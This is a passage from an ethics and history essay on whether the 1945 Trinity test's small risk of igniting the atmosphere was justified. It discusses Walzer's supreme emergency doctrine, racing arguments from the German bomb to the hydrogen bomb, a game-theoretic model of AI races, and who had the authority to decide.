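Walzer's doctrine gives states a right that he denies to individuals. A man about to be murdered may not kill an innocent person to save himself, even if he has no other way to survive. Walzer argues that we can live in a world where individuals are sometimes murdered, but that a world where entire peoples are enslaved or massacred is unbearable. A community has a way of life that its members inherited and want to pass on to their children. He doubts that the difference is just a matter of numbers, because large nations would then have more rights than small ones. He also thinks that leaders may sacrifice themselves, but not their fellow citizens, for a moral rule.

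These are good reasons to protect a people, but weaker reasons to protect a state. A state can cease to exist without anyone massacring its people, as East Germany did in 1990. *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"* examines what has to be at stake to invoke the doctrine, and whether our enemies could invoke it too. John Rawls restricts it to societies that respect human rights, so Britain could use it in 1940, but Nazi Germany could not have if their positions had been reversed. This restriction blocks the worst abuses in theory, but most governments believe that their own society qualifies.

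Some critics think nothing can justify killing civilians on purpose. Primoratz's *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster* contrasts this absolute view with Walzer's and favours a narrower, more specific exception than Walzer allows. Critics also point out that Walzer condemns terrorism without exception, although he calls the British campaign "terror bombing".

The philosopher Brian Orend argues that a supreme emergency can only excuse such killing, not justify it. A leader with an excuse has still done something wrong, but we blame him less because of the pressure he was under. This is a reasonable way to judge desperate people afterwards, but it doesn't help a government decide what to do. It also fits the Manhattan Project badly, because the project lasted for years and its leaders had time to think.

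Walzer's exception concerns deliberate killing, so a project whose danger is a side effect might not need it. Just war theory allows harm to civilians that an attacker foresees but does not intend, as long as the harm is proportionate. During the German bombing of Britain, many British officers wanted to keep to this rule by aiming only at military targets and actively trying to spare civilians. Nobody at Los Alamos intended to ignite the atmosphere, so the rule would seem to cover the Trinity test too.

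In *The supreme emergency of war*, Neu disagrees with Walzer about when a supreme emergency begins. He argues that leaders are already in one if they have moral reasons to do something that they foresee will kill innocent people, whether or not they intend the deaths. This makes the ordinary rule on side effects seem too lenient. But the physicists did not foresee that the air would ignite; at most, some thought it possible. Neu's argument applies more clearly to the fallout from later tests, if the planners expected it to reach people.

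### From some innocents to everyone

There is a strong argument that even supreme emergency cannot justify a risk to all of humanity, though it is the part of just war theory most likely to do so, because it allows the most terrible acts for the sake of survival. In 1940 Britain attacked German civilians to save the British and others from Nazi rule. But a government that risks igniting the atmosphere also endangers its own people, so if the gamble fails, it destroys the community it was trying to save. Walzer similarly thinks a limited nuclear war in Europe would be disproportionate, particularly because the dead would include many of the people the war was meant to defend.

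Walzer's reasons for valuing a community also count against the gamble. If a people matters because it can pass on a way of life to its children, then humanity matters at least as much, since its extinction would end every way of life.

The best reply is that putting something at risk is different from giving it up. A surgeon who operates on a dying patient risks the life he is trying to save, and he is right to do so if the operation is much safer than the disease. Suppose a country has a 10 per cent chance of destruction, and a new weapon would lower that to 9 per cent but add a three in a million chance that everyone dies. The weapon would remove more than 3,000 times as much risk to the country as it adds. The fact that the country is part of what it stakes therefore shows only that the risk must be much smaller than the gain, not that every risk is too large.

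But the surgeon's patient stands to benefit from the risk, while most of humanity would bear only the danger. Suppose there are 100 communities in the world, and we value them equally, as Walzer's remark about small nations suggests we should. A three in a million chance of losing them all is an expected loss of 0.0003 communities. To outweigh that loss, the weapon must reduce one community's chance of destruction by more than three in 10,000. If the future would otherwise bring 1,000 times as many communities, the expected loss is about 0.3, and the weapon must cut the chance by about 30 percentage points. Even then, the gamble might be proportionate for a people that is almost certain to be massacred and has a weapon that would probably save it, but not for a country that is slightly worried about a rival.

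Walzer extends the doctrine to nuclear weapons. He thinks threatening to destroy cities is immoral, but that states may make the threat because the danger from nuclear-armed rivals has made supreme emergency "a permanent condition". This weakens his first requirement, that the danger be imminent. A justification based on a permanent emergency may never expire, whereas the justification for bombing German cities lasted only about two years. He is stricter about using nuclear weapons, and thinks the danger of escalation rules out using them first.

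### July 1945

By the day of the Trinity test, Germany had surrendered and its bomb project was no longer a danger. Japan had not surrendered. According to Walzer, it had already lost the war but still had more than two million soldiers, and its leaders hoped to make an invasion so deadly that the Americans would negotiate. American planners thought the war might last until late 1946 and cause up to a million more American casualties, though historians have disputed that casualty figure. The recent battle for Okinawa had caused almost 80,000 American casualties and killed nearly all of the 120,000 Japanese defenders. In March, an American air raid had killed an estimated 100,000 people in Tokyo.

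The United States faced no disaster of its own in the war with Japan, so it was not in a supreme emergency in Walzer's sense. He argues that American leaders justified the atomic bombings by comparing them with other killing they themselves planned. They expected an invasion and more fire raids because they were demanding unconditional surrender. Walzer thinks justice required only Japan's defeat, not its complete overthrow, and that the Americans owed the Japanese "an experiment in negotiation" first. Negotiations might have failed, and people in occupied Asia would have kept dying while they lasted, but those were reasons to negotiate quickly and did not justify skipping the attempt.

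The Trinity test needs a separate judgement from the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The bombings deliberately killed civilians, so on Walzer's view only a supreme emergency could have justified them. The test was not an attack on anybody, so its risk of igniting the atmosphere had to meet only the ordinary standards for an unintended danger. Someone can therefore consistently accept the test and condemn the bombings.

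The Trinity test had a just cause, because Japan had been waging a war of conquest. Whether it was proportionate depends mainly on how much future lives count. If only living people count, even a small chance of ending the war weeks earlier would outweigh a risk at Compton's limit. If all of Kent's 10<sup>17</sup> future lives count too, no plausible gain in July 1945 would come close to outweighing that risk.

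Necessity is the hardest condition for Trinity's defenders to meet, because the alternatives included negotiation, a blockade and a delay for more calculations. But calling off the test alone would not have removed the danger. The Hiroshima bomb used a simpler uranium design that the Americans never tested in advance, and if a fission bomb could have set the air on fire, that one might have done so too. A government that took the risk seriously would have had to give up using the bomb as well as testing it.

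The benefits of the test also depended on what the Americans did with the bomb. If the test mainly helped them destroy cities more reliably, and destroying cities was wrong, that benefit can't help justify the test. Someone who agrees with Walzer that the bombings were wrong would have to defend the test by some other benefit, such as a demonstration over empty land or a stronger position in negotiations. Those uses were possible, but the American government was already choosing cities to bomb.

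### The 1996 advisory opinion

The International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) comes closest to a legal ruling on these questions. The United Nations General Assembly asked the court whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The court's answer was advisory, so it did not bind any state.

The judges agreed unanimously that no rule specifically authorises nuclear weapons, and that any threat or use must comply with the law of self-defence and the law of armed conflict. By eleven votes to three, they also found no comprehensive ban. They split seven to seven on the most important part of the answer, which passed on the casting vote of the president, Mohammed Bedjaoui. In that part, the court concluded that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would "generally" break the law of armed conflict, but could not decide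 whether it would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, "in which the very survival of a State would be at stake".

Three of the seven judges who voted against seem to have wanted a stricter answer, since they had also rejected the finding that there was no comprehensive ban. The close vote therefore does not mean that half the judges wanted to allow more.

Some states argued before the International Court of Justice that nuclear weapons could never be a proportionate means of self-defence, because escalation was so likely and would be so destructive. The Court declined to quantify the risk and told states only to bear the "profound risks" in mind when judging what is proportionate. It was more sceptical of the states that defended limited nuclear strikes, observing that none had specified when such a strike would be justified or shown that it would not lead to all-out nuclear war.

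The opinion resembles Walzer's doctrine, but its exception is less precise. It refers to the survival of a state, which might mean the survival of its people or only of its independence. The opinion also concerns threats and attacks, so it does not directly cover a weapons test with a dangerous side effect.

The court also did not settle whether neutrality forbids weapons whose effects spread to neutral territory. The Pacific island state of Nauru argued that neutrality protects a country from damage that crosses its border, as well as from invading armies. The judges agreed only that neutrality applies to every international war, "whatever its content". They based the possible exception on every state's right to survive. Neutral states have that right too, and the court did not explain how one state's right to survive could allow it to endanger the survival of all the others.

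## Does it matter that a rival would take the risk anyway?

A state that risks a catastrophe can tell its neighbours that holding back would not protect them, because an enemy would run the same risk and might use the weapon for worse ends. According to this racing argument, a dangerous project is justified because a rival would otherwise complete it first. The physicist Otto Frisch relied on it when people asked why he had not kept quiet in 1940, after he and Rudolf Peierls had worked out that a uranium bomb was practical. Ord quotes his answer that Britain was at war, the idea was "reasonably obvious", and some German scientists had very probably had it too.

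### Five claims in one

The argument combines five claims, and it fails in a different way depending on which of them is false.

| The government claims that | If this is false |
|---|---|
| The rival is trying to build the weapon | There is no race, and the project may start one |
| The rival can succeed | The project runs a risk to prevent something that won't happen |
| The rival's success would be worse than its own | There is no reason to run extra risks to come first |
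| Its own project makes the rival's success less likely or less harmful | The project adds a danger and removes none |
| No agreement would stop both sides | The project is unnecessary, because a safer option exists |

A government can be fairly confident of each of the five claims and still probably be wrong about at least one. If it is 80 per cent sure of each, and the claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is only about 33 per cent. That chance may justify the risk if the rival is Hitler, but the government should then count only about a third of the benefit it hoped for.

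Whether a project holds the rival back is especially easy to misjudge. Suppose the rival has a 10 per cent chance of getting the bomb if we do nothing. Our own project leaks ideas and shows that a bomb is possible, which raises the rival's chance to 15 per cent, but 12 of those 15 percentage points are cases where we finish first. The chance that only the rival has the bomb falls from 10 per cent to 3, while the chance that both sides have it rises from zero to 12 per cent. Whether this is an improvement depends on how dangerous it is for two enemies to have the bomb.

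### The German bomb

The Allies had good reason to fear a German bomb. A German chemist discovered fission in December 1938, and by the end of April 1939 the German war office had a secret nuclear project. Ord notes that German physicists saw the value of plutonium for a bomb by July 1940. In April 1942 they built a test reactor that produced more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before the Americans did. Germany could also have paid for a bomb, since it spent more on the V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project.

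The German project failed largely because it lacked exceptional scientists. Half of the German nuclear physicists whose work others had cited before 1933 emigrated. Those who stayed mismeasured how well graphite slows neutrons, so they relied on heavy water for their reactors. Most of it came from one plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. No German reactor ever sustained a chain reaction.

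The physicist Leo Szilard may have helped to keep the Germans on the wrong track by persuading Fermi not to publish the correct figure for how readily graphite absorbs neutrons. Soviet physicists did publish it, in 1940, but the Germans apparently didn't notice. Secrecy and sabotage could slow Germany down without any risk of igniting the atmosphere, so the Manhattan Project improved safety only by what it added to those measures. Mainly, it gave the Allies a bomb with which to threaten retaliation if Germany built one anyway.

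Ord thinks that racing was a reasonable way to keep Hitler from being the only leader with atomic weapons, although signs of the American work slightly sped up the German project and so probably raised the chance of a German bomb. He is more critical of the Allies' spying on the German project, which was surprisingly limited until after the Normandy landings of June 1944, when American agents hurried ahead of the troops to find out how far the project had got. So for most of the war, the Allies relied on a claim about their rival that they had made little effort to check.

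### Why Rotblat left

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, joined the Manhattan Project only to deter a German bomb. Miller (2005), in *leaving manhatten project*, quotes him as later saying that he "never envisaged that we should use it, not even against the Germans". At a dinner in March 1944, he heard General Groves say that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then losing thousands of people a day fighting Germany.

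By then Rotblat already doubted that the Germans would finish first, because the bomb was taking the Americans so long. In the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, he says that he kept working because the Germans might still find a shortcut. When he learned towards the end of 1944 that they had abandoned their project long before, he resigned, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

Holdren's *Retrospective* calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds, though many others had also joined because of Germany. *Rotblat Account* gives the reasons he heard for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some colleagues thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat says most scientists had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

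Only the reason about Japan could justify running a risk. Japan was not about to build a bomb, so this is an argument for shortening the war, not for winning a race. Rotblat was reporting conversations forty years later, and his account naturally favours him, as the man who left. But he doesn't claim to be better than the others, and says he can't guarantee that he wouldn't do the same again.

Few of Rotblat's colleagues heard his reasons for leaving at the time. The security chief at Los Alamos had a file accusing him of being a Soviet spy, and although Rotblat easily refuted it, the chief still forbade him to discuss them. The project had also become hard to stop for reasons unrelated to any enemy. Szilard recalled that James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, argued in 1945 that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars.

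The race with Germany also helped start the arms race with the Soviet Union. Soviet spies copied thousands of pages from the American and British projects, and historians often estimate that this saved the Soviet Union one or two years. It tested its own bomb in 1949.

### The advice of October 1949

After the Soviet test, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to rush to develop a hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949), which Oppenheimer chaired, met on 29 and 30 October. None of the eight members present supported a crash programme.

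They gave a determined effort a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years. If a fission bomb could ignite the deuterium, adding more of this cheap fuel would allow an explosion as large as anyone could deliver. A single bomb might devastate hundreds of square miles, so using it would kill enormous numbers of civilians.

Six members, including Oppenheimer and Conant, advised the government never to build it. They believed the "extreme dangers to mankind inherent in the proposal wholly outweigh any military advantage". One possible side effect was that radioactivity from a few very large bombs would spread around the world. The Commission later told President Truman that perhaps ten bombs might pollute the atmosphere to a dangerous extent, and that it did not yet have even a tentative answer. The six also feared deliberate use, because a bomb with no upper limit on its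 power might become "a weapon of genocide".

The majority gave no probability for any of these dangers, and didn't need to, because they thought the military advantage was close to nothing. The United States already had a large stock of atomic bombs, and they argued that if the Soviets attacked with a Super, reprisals with those bombs would be "comparably effective".

They answered the racing argument with the same point. An American Super would not deter the Soviets from building one, they wrote, and a Soviet Super would not leave the United States helpless. They added that the Soviets were by no means certain to produce one within a decade, which proved too optimistic.

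Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi wrote a separate opinion in stronger moral language. They called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the president to say publicly that developing it was wrong. They also proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge not to build such weapons. They thought the United States would very probably detect another power's test even without inspectors, and could answer a broken pledge with its atomic bombs.

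The majority wanted an unqualified commitment not to build the Super, while Fermi and Rabi, surprisingly, wanted one conditional on the Soviet response. If the weapon is evil in any light, it is hard to see why a Soviet refusal should make it acceptable. Perhaps they thought that using it would always be wrong but that having it might become necessary as a deterrent. At the 1954 hearing on Oppenheimer's security clearance, Fermi said his view had been that one should "try to outlaw the thing before it was born" (*In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, ed. Polenberg, 2002).

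### The case for building it

The five members of the Atomic Energy Commission disagreed about whether to develop the hydrogen bomb. Lilienthal (1949), the chairman, sent Truman their views that November in *Development of a “Super” Bomb*. He and two colleagues advised against the bomb. One of them, the physicist Henry Smyth, pointed out that a decision to wait was easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed.

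Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss, the other two commissioners, wanted to approach the Soviets secretly about controlling weapons of mass destruction, and to build the Super if that failed. Dean argued that renouncing the Super would give the Soviets a potential monopoly and might shake the confidence of America's allies in Western Europe. He also thought the Soviets might put off a war if they knew one American bomb could obliterate Moscow.

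Later that month Strauss wrote to Truman again. In *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) urged him to build the Super at the highest priority and set out the racing argument in numbered premises: the bomb was probably feasible, the Soviets were technically capable of making it, and "a government of atheists" was unlikely to be dissuaded. The last premise is weak, because cost or retaliation can deter atheists as well as anyone, and a government of believers was about to build the bomb itself. The premise about Soviet ability was much stronger, and the Commission agreed with it unanimously, judging that the Soviets could probably develop a Super in about the time the Americans would need.

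The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) concluded that it "would be intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb if the United States did not. Teller and the physicists Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez also pressed for it, as did Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy. York writes in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that supporters feared a country without it would sink to second-class status or have to surrender.

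On 31 January 1950, Truman announced that work would continue on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, until there was a satisfactory plan for the international control of atomic energy (Truman, 1950, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*).

Officially, the programme was only meant to find out whether the bomb was feasible. The National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a policy review that Truman ordered the same day, quotes a warning that a programme to determine feasibility might prejudge the larger decisions. The warning was reasonable, because the Advisory Committee had already explained that the only way to find out whether the Super worked was to build and explode one. According to Foster's *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*, Truman also ordered work on the means of delivering it to begin at the same time. The government would therefore have most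 of what it needed to use the bomb by the time it knew the bomb was feasible.

### Did the race turn out to be necessary?

The United States exploded its first hydrogen bomb in 1952. In August 1953, the Soviet Union tested a bomb that used some fusion but got most of its power from fission. The Soviets tested their first true hydrogen bomb in November 1955, and Strauss (1955) reported its yield to President Eisenhower as one to five megatons.

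These dates show that Strauss was right about Soviet ability, but not that the United States had to go first. If the Americans had waited until August 1953 and then taken three years, the Commission's estimate of the probable minimum, they would have had their own bomb around August 1956, about nine months after the Soviets. In the meantime, a Soviet leader with one or two hydrogen bombs would have faced a large American stock of atomic bombs.

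That might not have been very dangerous. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but the Soviets still blockaded Berlin in 1948. York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, concluded that the Advisory Committee had been basically right.

The calculation favours the committee, however, because the work might have taken longer than three years. If it had taken six, the Soviet monopoly would have lasted nearly four years, and nobody in 1949 could rule that out. But the calculation may also understate the committee's case, because it assumes that the Soviets would have worked just as fast without an American programme to catch up with. Dean's fear of a monopoly was therefore reasonable, but his confidence that renouncing the bomb would have "no good effect on the Kremlin" went beyond the evidence.

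### Racing to the precipice

When two states race, each may also cut corners because the other might be cutting them. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model this process. They designed the model for races to build AI, but it applies to other technologies where finishing first brings a large advantage. It works as follows:

- Each team has a capability *c*, which is a random number between 0 and some maximum *µ*.
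- Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins.
- The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

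Suppose two teams are racing, with *µ* and *e* both equal to 1. Team A has a capability of 0.8, Team B has 0.5, and both know this. If A chooses a safety level of 0.4, its score is also 0.4. B can beat that by cutting its own safety to just under 0.1, which gives it nearly a one in ten chance of success instead of none. A will therefore go no higher than 0.3, because at that level B could not overtake it even by dropping every precaution. A then wins the race, with a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

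If neither team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, both choose the same safety level, *s*. Cutting it by a small amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also adds *ε* to the chance of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at *se*/*µ* = 1/2. If *µ* and *e* are both 1, then *s* is 1/2, and so is the chance of disaster.

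The table gives the average chance of disaster for all possible capabilities when *µ* is 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 42% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, but it can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than taking risks. In that case, only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

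In the model, better information makes the race more dangerous on average. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and two teams that know they are close push each other to lower their safety levels. But knowledge of a large lead can make the race safer. If team A has a capability of 0.9 and team B only 0.1, and both know it, A can choose a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20 per cent chance of disaster. The Allies learned in late 1944 that they had a large lead, which in the model would have made them more careful, but they kept to their timetable.

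In the model, two governments can also both be right to use the racing argument and both end up worse off. When neither knows its own or its rival's capability, each has a 25 per cent chance of completing a successful project. If both chose complete safety, each would have a 50 per cent chance and there would be no disaster. But if only one did, its chance would fall to 12.5 per cent, and the chance of disaster would still be about 44 per cent.

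A neutral country that doesn't mind which team wins does best if one team drops out and the other knows it, because the remaining team then has no reason to skimp on safety. But the team that drops out gets nothing, by its own reckoning. The argument for racing therefore depends on how bad the rival's victory would be, and neutral countries don't have to accept a government's own estimate of that.

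In real races, unlike in the model, precautions don't always slow a team down. For example, the second team proposed by Ord could have checked the ignition calculations while everyone else kept building the bomb.

### Does it excuse the one who does it?

People sometimes shorten the racing argument to "someone else would have done it", implying that doing it made no difference. Whether that is true depends on the kind of risk. Ord points out that if Teller had been right about the atmosphere, a secret German bomb could have ignited it too. The doubt was about a fixed physical fact, so if Germany was certain to test a bomb, an American test added no danger.

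But if Germany had only a 10 per cent chance of testing a bomb, the American test still added nine-tenths of the risk, or 2.7 in a million at Compton's limit of three in a million. By July 1945 the chance of a German test was zero. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years later, but the American test did more than bring the danger forward. Without it, physicists would have had four more years to measure how nitrogen behaves and look for mistakes, and they could have warned everybody if they had found a real danger.

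The excuse that a rival would take the risk anyway is much weaker for fallout, because each bomb adds more. If ten Supers could have poisoned the air, then five American hydrogen bombs and five Soviet ones could have done it too, and neither state could have said that its share made no difference.

Taking a wrongful risk is still wrong even when a rival would have taken it anyway. If two burglars are on their way to the same house, the one who gets there first still wrongs the owner, although she would have lost her silver either way. If the excuse were valid, two states could both use it. The Americans and the Soviets could each build a dangerous weapon because the other would, and if the weapons then destroyed the world, neither side would be to blame, which is absurd.

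A much better reason for taking the risk is that someone worse would otherwise take it. Suppose a gun is lying on a table and a murderer is reaching for it. Somebody who grabs it first does nothing wrong, even if there is a small chance that it will go off in his hand. This was Rotblat's reason for working on the bomb. But it justifies only keeping the gun from the murderer, not shooting somebody else once the murderer has left. Similarly, the fear of a German bomb could justify building an American one, but not dropping it on Japan.

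### Was an agreement possible?

The failure of the Baruch Plan is the main evidence that states could not have agreed to control atomic weapons. Bohr had proposed in 1944 to tell the Soviets about the bomb before using it, hoping to avoid an arms race. He persuaded Roosevelt, but Churchill rejected the idea at once. Ord notes that Bohr's plan would have given away little, since Soviet spies were already learning the secrets, though nobody in the West knew this.

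In March 1946 the American advisers Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) proposed a more detailed scheme in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*. An international authority would run the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry, so that no country could secretly turn a power programme into a weapons programme. The financier Bernard Baruch took a modified version to the United Nations that June. He added that no country could veto its own punishment for breaking the rules, and that the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. A few days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning and destroying the bombs first. Each side was asking the other to take the first risk, and the talks had failed by the end of the year.

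Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure to reach a deal "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. The United States and the Soviet Union mistrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world. Soviet spies had probably reported in early 1945 that the United States and Britain were buying up the world's uranium, which likely added to the mistrust. By mid-1946 the American government had also given up hope of a deal. But Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side.

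A very ambitious agreement was probably out of reach in 1946, but that doesn't mean every agreement was. Some American scientists thought their own government was partly at fault, and one group criticised it in the Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1949) for presenting its proposals as take-it-or-leave-it. Smyth also told Truman that the Soviet bomb had made the Baruch Plan outmoded and that a new approach was needed.

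The pledge that Fermi and Rabi suggested in 1949 asked for much less than the Baruch Plan. Neither side had a hydrogen bomb to give up yet, and neither would have had to let inspectors into its factories. The Advisory Committee thought a working design might take many tests, which would have given the other side several chances to notice cheating. But a state could have done everything short of testing and then broken its promise with a head start, and there was little reason to trust Stalin's word.

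The United States never found out whether Stalin would have accepted, because Truman announced the programme without first making the offer. Even Dean and Strauss, the two commissioners who wanted the bomb, had recommended secret talks before building it. Talks might have taken a few months, but the Commission expected the programme to last at least three years. If the Soviets had refused, the United States would have lost little time and would have had some evidence that no agreement was possible.

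In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space, and relied on their own instruments to detect cheating. By then Stalin was dead and all three countries had hydrogen bombs. The treaty shows that Fermi and Rabi were right about detection, but not that the Soviets would have agreed in 1949 to the pledge the two men proposed.

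## Who has the authority to decide?

Truman heard from two official bodies before he decided on the hydrogen bomb, and he announced his decision publicly. During the Second World War, unelected scientists and soldiers made most of the dangerous decisions, and in one case a physicist acted almost alone.

### The reactor under the football stadium

In the autumn of 1942, Compton needed somewhere to build the world's first nuclear reactor, a pile of graphite bricks and uranium that would show whether a controlled chain reaction was possible. He had picked a site in a forest about 25 miles from Chicago, but the construction workers went on strike. Fermi suggested building it instead in a squash court under the stands of a disused football stadium on the University of Chicago campus. Compton told him to go ahead, and did not inform the university's president, Robert Hutchins.

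The University of Chicago's *Race to the first nuclear chain reaction* quotes Compton's reasons for deciding without Hutchins. Compton wrote that Hutchins, a lawyer, "was in no position to make an independent judgment of the hazards involved". He thought Hutchins could only say no if he considered the university's welfare. Compton believed that answer would be wrong, so he "assumed the responsibility" himself.

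The first reason is weak. Fermi had calculated that the reaction would take some minutes to double its power, which left plenty of time to control it, and Compton had checked the calculation. Hutchins, a former law school dean, could have followed that. The second reason is better, because Hutchins's job was to protect a university, not to win a war. But that was a reason to ask someone with wider responsibilities, which Compton didn't do either. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, he informed neither General Groves nor the S-1 Executive Committee, which supervised the research. When the committee found out, Groves and a group of scientists that included Lawrence and Oppenheimer took several days to satisfy themselves that the pile posed little danger.

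Compton could have spared those days beforehand. The pile produced its chain reaction on 2 December, nearly a month ahead of his own forecast.

A runaway reaction in the Chicago pile might have spread radioactivity through a crowded district. Moreno's claim in The Hastings Center essay that a mistake would have destroyed a large part of the city is surely too strong, because a pile of natural uranium can't explode like a bomb. Someone who assumes responsibility normally agrees to answer for the result, for example by resigning or standing trial. Compton could have done that for a wrecked squash court, but hardly for a poisoned city, and if the atmosphere had ignited, nobody would have survived to hold him responsible. The same goes for the head of an AI company who takes a comparable risk.

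### What Congress knew

Congress paid for the bomb, but very few of its members knew it. In 1944 alone it authorised $800 million for the project, according to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. A memo by Patterson (1945), the under secretary of war, states that the money came from the budgets for the Army's engineers and for "Expediting Production". Officials had mentioned the project "in a general way" to a House subcommittee in secret sessions, and said it was the reason for the large requests. Seven of the 531 members of Congress knew the secret, including Sam Rayburn, the Speaker of the House, according to *The Shadowy Story of Oppenheimer and Congress* (2024), a podcast transcript.

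Others asked questions but didn't get answers. In 1943 Truman, then a senator investigating defence contracts, came across a suspicious plant in Washington state. The secretary of war, Henry Stimson, telephoned and asked him to leave it alone. Roosevelt did not tell Truman about the atomic bomb even after he became vice president.

The project's leaders planned to inform the public only after they had used the bomb. In *The Smyth Report*, Wellerstein (2017) describes how they had the physicist Henry Smyth write a technical history, which they released within days of the bombing of Nagasaki. Smyth wrote that people needed some basic facts to make informed decisions about atomic energy. Information released afterwards can help voters decide whether to regulate reactors or ban further tests, but not whether to accept the risk that the first test would kill them all.

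Ross (2025), in *We're Still Living With the Decisions Made During the Trinity Tests*, describes a petition against using the bomb that Szilard drafted in 1945 and 70 Chicago scientists endorsed. Szilard thought secrecy had denied the public any chance to deliberate on an irrevocable decision. His colleague Eugene Rabinowitch wrote that many scientists suspected the secrecy was now aimed at the American people, since Japan could do nothing with the information. A simpler explanation for some of the secrecy is that officials wanted the bomb to come as a shock. The Chicago group even discussed giving up the test, according to CERN Courier.

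Teller recalled Oppenheimer saying at Los Alamos that scientists had no business exerting political pressure. Teller later fell out with him and may have been unfair, but the physicist Robert Wilson remembered something similar. When Wilson organised a meeting about the project's future, Oppenheimer warned him that it would get him into trouble, then attended and argued that people with more expertise would settle the political questions. Leaving political decisions to politicians works only if scientists tell them what decisions they face.

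### Did any elected official hear about the ignition worry?

Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner who leaked the Pentagon Papers, is the usual source for the claim that no elected American official knew of the risk. The claim is plausible but unproven. Kent and Ord name no American politician who knew, and neither does Ellsberg in a long interview on the subject with The Real News Network. But officials briefed Congress off the record, and Roosevelt often did business in unrecorded conversations, so the lack of a document is only weak evidence that no politician knew.

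Truman got his first full briefing on the bomb from Stimson and Groves on 25 April 1945. *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (Groves, 1945), prepared two days earlier, opens with the bomb's expected benefits, which were helping to win the war more quickly, saving American lives and making the country safer afterwards. Both men were responsible for the project, so Truman depended on them to raise any objections to it.

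If the claim is true, Hitler was the only head of government known to have heard of such a danger before 1945, and the evidence that he had heard of it depends on Speer's memoir.

Whether anyone ought to have told Truman depends on what the scientists believed. Engineers don't report every worry they have looked into and dismissed, and Bethe had dismissed this one. Compton had a much stronger duty to report it if he really thought the chance was just under three in a million. Ellsberg says that Fermi put the chance that they had overlooked some fatal effect at about 10 per cent. That would mean 230 million expected deaths, and keeping such an estimate from the president would have been monstrous. But Ellsberg gives no source for the figure in the interview, where he also gets the date of the Trinity test wrong by ten days. Bethe said that Fermi did not believe in the danger.

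Elsewhere in his Real News Network interview, Ellsberg also complains that no scientist came forward to warn people. But scientists who agreed with Bethe would have seen no danger to warn them about.

### Knowledge, speed and secrecy

The best argument for leaving such decisions to experts is that they were right that the Trinity test would not ignite the atmosphere. Bunk's *How do you end up nervously joking about maybe ending the world?* assumes that ordinary people would refuse an experiment with even a very small chance of destroying the world. If so, a referendum in 1945 would have stopped the test because of a danger that did not exist. Bridgman, who won the Nobel Prize in physics in 1946, couldn't assess the danger himself, so the average voter couldn't have either.

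Governments also need to act quickly and keep secrets from their enemies. A president who hears that missiles are on their way may have only minutes to respond, and a public debate about the atomic bomb in 1943 would have revealed to Germany that the Americans thought such a weapon was possible.

A retaliatory strike has to be ordered quickly, which is a good reason to let one person decide. Speed is a poor reason to let only a few people decide whether to develop a weapon, because development leaves time to consult others. Three years passed between Teller asking whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere and the Trinity test. Secrecy rules out a referendum, but a few more people can still be told. About 120,000 people were working on the Manhattan Project, some of them Soviet spies, so telling a dozen senators about the possibility of ignition would have added very little to the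 danger of a leak.

### Guardians and monarchs

In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), the political scientist Robert Dahl calls rule by a specially qualified minority "guardianship", after the guardians in Plato's *Republic*. He thinks Americans had handed nuclear policy over to guardians without ever properly deciding to. Guardians would need technical knowledge, better moral judgement than other people, and a reliable wish to serve the common good. Dahl sees no reason to think that experts have more of the last two than anyone else.

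His argument applies to Compton's limit. Bethe was better qualified than almost anyone to judge whether nitrogen would burn. But whether a three-in-a-million risk is acceptable depends mainly on how bad extinction would be compared with a longer war or a defeat, and training in physics doesn't help with that.

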